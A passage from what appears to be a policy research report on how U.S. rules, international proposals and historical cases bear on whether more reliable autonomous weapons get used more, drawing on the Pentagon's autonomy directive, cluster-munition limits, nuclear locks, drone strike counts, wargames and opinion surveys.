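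The reviewers ask for test plans before development and results before fielding. The tests must assess how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get an operator's input. Operators must understand its limits and have a clear way to switch it off. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must monitor it in service for changes that could make it fail. Research on robustness, calibration, abort signals or geographical limits could help a weapon pass this review.

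The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that the chance and consequences of failure are minimal. Its glossary explains that this means cutting unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," rather than seeking the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. The research chief oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive doesn't specify any.

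Without a numerical standard, much depends on how many trials officials fund. If a weapon makes no wrongful attack in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of wrongful attacks per trial is below roughly 3/*n*. They need about 300 clean trials to show a rate under 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show one under 0.1 per cent. After 30 clean trials, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent. Testers also need a new set of trials for each kind of place and enemy that might change the result. The directive would let one official accept 30 clean trials as sufficient and another refuse to sign on the same evidence.

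An "unintended engagement" is, roughly, an attack on a target the commander or operator did not mean to attack, or one that causes unacceptable collateral damage. If a drone accurately kills people its commander wrongly chose to target, the attack is not unintended in the first sense. A separate legal review is supposed to check that the weapon is consistent with the law of war, but it takes place before anyone knows whom a particular commander will target.

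### What the directive leaves out

The three officials never review most guided weapons. The largest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a column they have found, and autonomous when they send it to look for tanks.

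Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, such as Phalanx, are also exempt if they fire at objects and an operator supervises them. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so a supervised gun on a robot boat can now go into service without the senior review. Jammers and other devices that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are exempt too. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, or software that is not part of a weapon system.

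Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests if the directive covers them, but they skip review by senior officials, who might have asked whether the tests were good enough.

AI may now influence attacks most through software that proposes targets, which the directive regulates lightly. A system that finds and ranks targets can count as semi-autonomous, or as no weapon at all, as long as a person makes the selection. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software, from sensor feeds to the choice of what to strike, as a weapon system. Currently, a single drone that chooses which truck to attack needs three senior signatures, while a program that suggests a thousand targets to hurried analysts may need none. Where no signatures are needed, making the program more accurate would not remove any barrier to its use under the directive.

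### Waivers and changes up to December 2026

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The Department of Defense's earlier directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), didn't let the waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, and any one of four senior officials can now ask for a waiver. Losing the exception may matter little, since another part of the directive and other Pentagon rules still call for legal review. By its terms, the waiver doesn't cancel the duty to test either, but it does mean that no senior official has to confirm that the testing was adequate.

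Congress has since required the defense secretary to give notice of waivers (*Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, reproduced by AGORA). No waiver is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that nobody has used one. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the review process, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon.

The same secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the review has stopped anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a congressional research paper from 2019, seven years after the directive began, which found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. The reviews may have been secret, nobody may have wanted an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, or developers may have kept a person in charge of selecting targets to avoid needing three signatures. Only in the last case did the directive limit the use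 of autonomy, so only in that case would better reliability increase it, by giving developers a reason to apply for review.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The revision was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). No new version appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text seems to have remained in force.

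The memorandum tells agencies to prioritize work that makes AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable "in fulfillment of mission requirements", and to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Steerability here means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the updated directive is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. Researchers who work on any of the four properties can assume that the American government sees their results as a way to adopt AI faster.

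### A restraint or a licence

People who worked on the directive describe it as a way to get autonomous weapons safely into service. Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Advocates and experts interviewed a few weeks later thought the revision had made the review easier to use (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers, and imposed no major new limits. A company that cannot tell what reviewers want may give up on a weapon, so a clear procedure can lead to more weapons even if the standard stays the same.

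Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons, while CSIS calls the senior review incredibly rigorous. Both can be right, because a demanding test is meant to block weapons that fail it today and allow them once engineers have fixed the problem.

Without any test, the armed services might field worse weapons sooner, in which case the test restrains them. But an officer who had to take personal responsibility for an untested weapon might refuse to use it, and then the test makes its use more likely because it protects her from blame if she approves it. A weapon can also stay certified when it is used in conditions that differ from those of the test. The reviewers may have seen excellent results from the desert, while a captain in a port city two years later may know only that the weapon passed.

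### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, proposed rules for autonomous weapons in 2021. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on those that target people. States would limit what all other autonomous weapons may attack, for how long, over how large an area and in which situations, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and step in.

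Under this proposal, research on predictability can move a weapon from the banned class to the restricted one, but research on accuracy alone might not. If engineers halve a recogniser's errors but cannot say when the rest will occur, users still cannot foresee what the weapon will do. Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs would help more, because users could then tell when to distrust the recogniser. The surroundings also matter, since a munition that searches for warships may be predictable enough in an empty stretch of ocean but not in a busy strait.

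Critics can fairly say that a ban on unpredictable weapons invites states to build predictable ones. The ICRC guards against this by also proposing restrictions on weapons that escape the ban. Such weapons could, for instance, be limited to attacking objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. Predictable weapons would have few permitted uses if states adopted the whole package, but many if states kept the predictability test and dropped the restrictions during negotiations, and the weapons industry would then know to work on making weapons predictable.

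No improvement in reliability would make weapons that target people permissible under the ban. Campaigners want the ban partly because the law protects people according to what they are doing, which a sensor may be unable to detect. A machine that attacks anyone carrying a rifle, and recognises rifles perfectly, will still attack a farmer guarding his sheep, a policeman and a wounded soldier who has not yet let go of his weapon, even though its makers could truthfully report 100 per cent accuracy at finding armed men.

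Campaigners also object on moral grounds. They think a machine that kills someone because he matches a pattern denies him the recognition that another person ought to give him before taking his life. This objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. A ban would also help against militias like the one described earlier, because it would at least stop lawful governments from developing and exporting drones that can hunt an ethnic group.

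Opponents reply that machines might one day kill fewer civilians than frightened or angry soldiers do, so a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. They can also point out that a tank has a crew, so a weapon that attacks only vehicles still kills people. Even so, the line between people and objects is easier to apply than an accuracy threshold, because an inspector can check what a weapon's software searches for without the secret test data needed to check an error rate. She would have to check again after every software update, though, since a new target list is quick to install.

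### The talks in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular arms. One protocol, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It is a useful comparison because making a blinding laser more accurate doesn't make it lawful. States began to discuss autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts that first met in 2017. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

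The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Anews reports that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

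How much a reliability test can restrain a state depends partly on the test's legal force. A government can drop a political declaration immediately. A state that wants to leave the convention or one of its protocols has to wait a year, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting stops. That delay would matter a great deal for a weapon that a government suddenly wanted. But states that foresee a war can leave beforehand. Lithuania withdrew from a separate treaty against cluster munitions in March 2025 because of the threat from Russia. A protocol also binds only the states that join it, and those most interested in autonomous weapons may stay out.

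There is no treaty text yet, so a laboratory cannot know whether its work would help a weapon pass an international test. It can look for an answer in the draft, particularly whether the draft contains only a predictability test or also limits on targets that apply regardless of test results.

### The 1 per cent limit on cluster munitions

The United States has already tried to make reliability a condition of using a controversial weapon, the cluster munition. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many small explosives, called submunitions. Those that fail to go off can kill farmers and children years later. A rocket with 600 submunitions leaves six unexploded at a failure rate of 1 per cent and 60 at 10 per cent, so making these weapons more reliable directly protects civilians.

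In 2008 more than 100 states agreed the text of a treaty that bans most cluster munitions. The United States stayed out, but a few weeks later, in June, its defense secretary, Robert Gates, decided that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. The policy gave industry ten years to produce munitions that met this limit, and until then a senior regional commander would have to approve any use of those that didn't.

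Industry did not produce enough replacements. On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the limit would have taken full effect, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a new policy that removed the deadline. Commanders could keep approving the older munitions until better ones replaced them. The Pentagon argued that the weapons were legitimate and useful, and that giving them up without replacements would risk failure in a major war. Officials were thinking particularly of North Korea. The new policy kept the limit as a safety standard for future purchases.

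Engineers failed to meet the standard, and American forces kept cluster munitions anyway. Had the engineers succeeded, the forces would still have kept the weapons but left fewer duds. This fits the reply to the worry, at least for fielding. The effect on use is less clear. American forces hardly used cluster munitions after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when duds had endangered their own troops as well as civilians. Unreliability, along with international stigma, may have discouraged commanders from using the weapons, even though it did not lead the Pentagon to scrap its stocks.

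Congress had barred by law the export of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent. In July 2023, when Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells, President Biden waived this limit too and sent it American cluster shells whose failure rate the Pentagon put at no more than 2.35 per cent. Still, the law forced the president to make the decision himself and defend it in public, which an internal Pentagon memorandum would not have done.

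Britain followed the rules of engagement that kept the radar-only Brimstone out of use. But the RAF had other precision weapons for the same jobs, and civilian deaths damaged the campaign it was trying to win. By contrast, the Pentagon believed it had no adequate substitute for cluster munitions in a Korean war, and Ukraine was running out of alternatives. A reliability rule probably holds best when an armed force can do the job another way, though two weapons are too few to prove this. For autonomous weapons, this suggests that a rule will restrain a government far better in a small war of choice than in a war for survival.

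### Fewer people to check

A government can also leave a rule in place and remove the people who enforce it. The directive relies heavily on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether weapons under its oversight have met them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut roughly in half within seven days, according to War on the Rocks. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The armed services must still test those weapons, but an independent office no longer examines the results, and a service that wants a weapon has an interest in finding that it works.

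If a weapon cannot enter service until the test office has reported, cutting the office's staff might delay it. Removing programmes from the office's list prevents that delay but loosens the reliability condition. Engineers then gain less by making a weapon reliable, since a less reliable one may also pass.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 went further by creating a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although no such waiver is publicly known. To meet the strategy's target of adopting leading AI models within 30 days of their release, a team that wanted 3,000 trials of a new model in one military role would have to run and mark 100 a day. Computers can do this for questions with known answers, but not for exercises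 in which real officers decide whether to believe the model.

If War on the Rocks is right that operators refuse to use AI they do not trust, this haste may backfire, because weaker rules could reduce the use of AI. That would count against the assumption, shared by officials who see tests as obstacles and campaigners who see them as restraints, that testing limits use.

The June memorandum makes assurance one of four pillars of policy and requires standard test methods within 120 days. But according to the same article, it makes no office responsible for this checking and directs no money to it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI office had taken on the work in practice, but then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order.

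### Ten projects under audit

Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gave an unusual view inside the system on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials who were building ten weapons and tools that use AI, some of them to identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

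- Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from 2021.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.
- The division that helps to teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

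Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. A careful team should find risks, so the six that reported them may be more diligent than the other four. Even if GAO had drawn its ten projects at random from the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, four out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 12 to 74 per cent of the whole.

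The tenets are weaker than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO review, told NPR that they came in a memo, not a department instruction. The survey therefore shows how teams treat a standard that nobody enforces. Its finding on monitoring is the most relevant to autonomous weapons, because the directive requires monitoring before the senior officials approve a weapon for fielding. A team that does not know who will monitor its system could not honestly pass that part of the approval process. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to clarify the duties of its AI oversight office and to address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

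### The new targeting doctrine and the new command

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how its forces choose targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained it and described it in a report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

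The doctrine cites speed and competition as the reasons for the change. The passages Bloomberg quotes do not make the change conditional on a particular level of reliability. The doctrine says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the chapter is about the future. Doctrine cannot approve a weapon, so an autonomous system of the kind the chapter describes would still need the senior review. However, the officials conducting that review would be reading a doctrine that treats such systems as a likely necessity.

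Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is to have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a military service, for which the Pentagon needs legislation. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command in the meantime. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team will test a way of buying weapons that moves money and decisions closer to front-line units. Those units know best whether a drone works in their own sector, but they would struggle to find a fault that occurs one day in 1,000.

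In November Hegseth also issued guidance to shorten the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons would be exempt from the senior review anyway, because they target objects to defend bases and vehicles, and an operator supervises them. Speeding up their approval is therefore a smaller change than speeding up approval of drones that seek out targets.

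Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that a memo of 30 November set dates for the new command. The Pentagon planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the year, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command begin work by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo. Vincent's report mentions no change in who approves autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 directive, the command would need the same three signatures as anyone else to field an autonomous weapon that isn't exempt, unless the deputy secretary waived them.

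## Estimate how far use rises when a weapon becomes more dependable

If a commander grounds her drones only because a fault makes her distrust them, she will fly them more once engineers fix it. Someone deciding whether to fund the repair also needs to know how much more, because a 10 per cent rise in attacks may call for a different decision than a tenfold rise.

The best estimate would come from comparing two similar units in the same war, one with the old drone and one with the repaired drone. The comparison would have to count all of each unit's attacks, including artillery strikes, because a drone attack that replaces an artillery strike adds nothing to the total. No army is known to have published such a comparison. One substitute is the history of earlier weapons, which covers real attacks made while many things were changing at once. Researchers could change one thing at a time in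 wargames and surveys, the other substitute, but the attacks were hypothetical.

### Nuclear safety devices and coded locks

Designers of nuclear weapons want a bomb that always works when the president orders it and never works otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The two aims conflict because a lock that stops a thief can also stop a crew whose codes haven't arrived.

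Safety devices guard against accidents. In newer American weapons, a switch called a strong link keeps electricity from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals. A part called a weak link fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can damage the strong link. Since 1968, American designers have aimed for a chance of accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash.

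Coded locks known as permissive action links guard against unauthorised use by preventing a crew from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher up the chain of command. In 1960, members of Congress who toured bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop a foreign pilot from taking off with one. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO.

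The locks may have led the United States to field more nuclear weapons. It had roughly 3,000 in Europe at the start of the 1960s and about 7,000 by the end of the decade. A president who controlled the codes ran less risk when he put bombs on an ally's airfield, and Congress had less reason to demand their return. But the United States had been sending the weapons to Europe since 1954, eight years before Kennedy's order, and its missile submarines went without such locks until the 1990s. The locks probably made it easier to station weapons near foreign troops, but the United States was willing to field thousands of others without them.

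Accidents restrained one kind of deployment. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice. The United States then stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes this crash and many other dangerous incidents involving American nuclear weapons. With safer bombs, the United States might have continued the flights, although they were expensive and long-range missiles had already made them less important.

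In the 1980s, Dan Caldwell and others suggested that the United States offer the locks to other nuclear states, which raised the same question. A government that stores its warheads in pieces for fear of theft or mutiny might assemble them and send them to front-line bases once it had locks. Each weapon would then be harder to steal, but more would be ready to fire. After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal but did not share the locks, so this case cannot show whether they would have had that effect.

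None of this deployment led to use. The United States used two nuclear weapons in 1945 and has used none since, either in the 17 years before Kennedy's order or after it. Its presidents held back because they feared retaliation, felt moral revulsion, and saw no target that seemed worth the consequences. Better locks do not weaken any of these restraints. The nuclear record therefore shows that an armed force can deploy a more controllable weapon widely and never attack with it. But it gives little reason to expect the same of drones, because a drone attack on a supply truck does not put the attacker's cities at risk.

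### Guided bombs

Guided bombs offer evidence on whether dependability increases use, because air forces have used them in many wars. Critics argue that precision makes officials more willing to approve an attack, because they expect it to kill few civilians. Defenders reply that precision spares people who live near a target.

According to US Air Force counts, about 8 per cent of the roughly 230,000 bombs and missiles dropped or fired by aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War were guided. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the share was about 68 per cent, but the total was only about 29,000. The number of guided weapons therefore rose only slightly, from around 18,000 to 20,000, while the number of unguided ones fell from around 212,000 to 9,000.

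These figures count munitions, not attacks, so the fall of almost 90 per cent does not show that precision reduced the use of force. A bridge that once took dozens of bombs to destroy may now take one or two guided ones, but that is still one attack. The wars also differed. In 1991 aircraft spent weeks bombing an army dug into the desert before the ground offensive began.

The defenders are right about attacks that would have happened anyway, since a more accurate bomb dropped on the same building will usually kill fewer people nearby. But suppose that, to protect civilians, an air force forbids any strike that it expects to kill more than five of them. It expects an unguided bomb on a certain headquarters to kill 12, so it does not attack. It expects a guided bomb to kill four, so it does. Those four deaths would result from a strike that the air force would not have made without the guided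 bomb. To judge the overall effect of precision, an analyst would need to know how many strikes would have happened anyway and how many happened only because the weapon was more accurate, and counts of bombs do not show this.

They also do not show whether guided bombs make governments more willing to go to war. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo and lost nobody in combat. Its aircraft mostly stayed high enough to avoid many of the air defences, and guided weapons made it practical to hit buildings in cities from that height. Without guided weapons, NATO could plausibly have bombed less accurately, sent troops or stayed out. If it would have stayed out, precision caused NATO to go to war, but if it would have fought anyway, precision made the war less bloody.

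### Armed drones

An armed drone can watch a target for hours before firing a guided missile, and has no pilot on board who could be killed. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps argued in 2014 that such weapons make it easier for leaders to resort to force. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) describes this as a common view among scholars, who expect states to use force over a wider range of issues when they have less to lose. Peter Asaro's *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008) had discussed the same worry about robots and noted that it applies to any technology that protects one's own soldiers.

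The number of American strikes appears to support them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under President George W. Bush and 563 under President Obama, most of them by drones. Most of the strikes were probably additional and did not replace another kind of attack, since no president was likely to send soldiers or piloted bombers into Pakistan's tribal areas hundreds of times.

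However, dependability doesn't explain the rise. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that almost half of the Predator drones the Air Force had bought had suffered a major accident. The Air Force would hardly have tolerated that record in a piloted aircraft, but it kept flying Predators because their crews sat safely in distant control stations. The drones were useful because they could stay overhead long enough to find the right house and were precise enough to hit it.

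Drone strikes in Pakistan also nearly stopped, although the drones had become no less reliable. The Bureau counted 128 strikes there in 2010 and three in 2016. American troops had been leaving neighbouring Afghanistan, Pakistan objected to the strikes, and in 2013 Obama tightened the rules for attacks outside war zones. An analyst might have concluded that better drones lead to many more attacks or to far fewer, depending on whether the count ended or began in 2010. Policy reduced the number of strikes more than fortyfold, and a change that large could easily hide the effect of an improvement in the drone.

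Obama's rules required near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. In practice, only a precise weapon whose operators could watch the target for a long time could meet that condition. Precision therefore helped keep some strikes permissible even as the number of strikes fell, and may have made those strikes less deadly to bystanders.

### Wargames about a lost drone

Lin-Greenberg's wargames test how a government responds after an enemy shoots down one of its aircraft. They measure one kind of decision to use force, since retaliation may widen the fight.

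He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams, each playing a US military planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia uses a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

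None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and a show of force. One participant concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on one of the crewed-aircraft teams said that "the gloves are off", and two of those three teams also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

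Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three teams were going to recommend strikes whatever they read, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed-aircraft group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario, offering five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even compared with versions in which the pilot survived.

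Drones may still cause more incidents. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone because they expect little retaliation. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. According to Boston University's account of his talk on the book, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, he calls the greater frequency of conflict a moral hazard, because leaders take more risks when they have less to lose.

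The two effects can offset each other. Suppose a country flies crewed patrols near a rival, the rival shoots down four aircraft in ten years, and each loss has a 25 per cent chance of leading to airstrikes. On average, the country can expect one exchange of airstrikes in that time. If it switches to drones and each loss has only a 5 per cent chance of leading to airstrikes, the rival would have to shoot down more than 20 drones in ten years before the expected number of exchanges rose. These percentages are invented. Real ones can't be drawn from the wargames, because Lin-Greenberg designed them to compare responses, not to predict how often a real crisis would escalate.

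He also did not vary reliability. Both aircraft had worked properly until the missile hit them, and they differed only in whether people were on board. The drone was also remotely piloted and unarmed. If an autonomous drone fired first by mistake and killed Katunian soldiers, their government might be as angry as the teams that lost the MC-12, because it too would have lost people.

### Experiments on accuracy and public support

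Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) tested the effect of accuracy directly in *Algorithmic Aversion*. They surveyed 999 American adults in June 2022 about an imaginary UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village. Respondents said whether he should use a drone whose human pilot chooses what to hit or an autonomous drone that chooses by itself.

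The researchers randomly assigned respondents to five groups. One group read nothing about how often either drone mistook civilians for insurgents. The other four read that the risk in earlier operations had been the same for both drones or higher for the piloted one, depending on the group. The researchers based these risks partly on data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes was a civilian.

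*Algorithmic Aversion* gives the share of support in the first group and reports the differences between groups as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of preferring the autonomous drone doubled, for instance from 1:10 to 2:10. The approximate percentages below are calculated from those ratios.

| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
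|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Same for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 (not statistically significant) | about 66% |

Support rose steeply once the autonomous drone became safer than the piloted one, then hardly changed. If commanders reacted the same way, research that took a weapon from slightly worse than a human operator to slightly better would greatly increase its use, and further improvement would save civilians without increasing use much. A funder would then care at least as much about how the weapon compares with a human operator as about the size of the improvement.

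Some of the original dislike came from beliefs about accuracy. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents guessed that the risk of choosing the wrong target was 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, and about a third of respondents stayed with the piloted drone even when they knew it was much more dangerous to civilians.

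The researchers also tested objections to autonomous weapons based on accountability and human dignity. The fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful deaths, but this did not significantly raise support. In a follow-up survey, people who worried more about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, though many of them seemed willing to set that worry aside when the machine was safer. The researchers conclude that a ban might lose public support if autonomous weapons became better than people at telling fighters from civilians.

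Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues' *Mind over Metal* later tested this with an experiment in Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

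Plain opinion polls are less informative. *Algorithmic Aversion* cites one in which about 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and another in which about 61 per cent of people across many countries did. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) points out that someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so such polls don't separate views on autonomy from views on weapons in general. The Prague design avoids this problem by offering two weapons that differ only in who chooses the target and how often they err.

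In that design, respondents chose between two drones and could not call off the attack. Even if every respondent had switched to the autonomous drone, the commander would still have made one strike on one village. The experiment therefore measures which weapon people would substitute for another and cannot show whether accuracy leads to more strikes.

### Attitudes to military AI in nine countries

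A larger and more recent survey covers uses of AI that the drone experiments leave out. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in January 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The sample had 1,000 people from each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

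The fully autonomous defence system had the least support in every country, but its average score fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Respondents were more comfortable with software that suggests targets or options for attack. The public may therefore resist an autonomous drone but accept a program that proposes a thousand targets a day.

Belief in the benefits of AI predicted support best. Respondents scored the six military uses an average of 0.45 points higher for each extra point in their rating of AI's benefits to society, compared with only 0.17 points for each extra point in their willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines that kill was almost unrelated to average support across the six uses, but stronger opponents were clearly less supportive of the autonomous system. Surprisingly, respondents who saw more danger in AI were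 slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these respondents may regard AI as powerful and fear that a country without it would be vulnerable.

If belief in AI's benefits causes this support, dependable civilian AI could make military AI more acceptable. Someone whose car has driven itself safely for years may come to trust machines with other tasks. But the survey measured attitudes only once, so it can't show that one causes the other. General enthusiasm for technology could explain both. Jungherr and colleagues did not vary the systems' reliability, and they say they do not observe how attitudes turn into policy.

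### What officers and cadets trust

Officers' attitudes bear more directly on the decision, since some officers will choose the weapon. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied these attitudes with *conjoint experiments*, in which officers rate AI systems whose attributes, such as purpose and level of human supervision, vary at random. Researchers then compare the ratings to see how much each attribute matters when the others vary too. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes one such experiment with nine attributes, which covered how the military uses the technology, what it achieves and who oversees it.

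The personnel he surveyed were most comfortable with non-lethal AI and would trust lethal AI more if it protected their own troops, according to Higher Education Whisperer (2024), a blog whose writer discussed the work with him. This fits the histories of Patriot and Lavender, where danger to friendly forces seemed to matter more than danger to foreign civilians.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He asked about AI that helps senior leaders with strategic decisions, and found that officers' trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations together. Better technical performance alone may not gain the trust of an officer who dislikes a system's purpose or how her superiors supervise it.

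Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve such technologies without trusting them. This weakens the worry that safety research will make use more likely. If an officer would approve the weapon anyway, raising her trust in it may change how closely she supervises it more than how often she uses it.

We can learn less from cadets' attitudes. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) notes that researchers often assume junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. Even if they do, it will be years before a cadet decides whether a brigade uses autonomous drones, and by then she will have seen real systems succeed or fail.

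In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested people's behaviour instead of asking about trust. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, then offered them advice from a human or an AI. How much people relied on the advice depended partly on what they knew about AI and partly on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. A good reputation can therefore increase reliance even when the system hasn't improved. The task resembles using software that proposes targets, but the participants were members of the public and their mistakes could not kill anyone.

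### The political cost of sending soldiers

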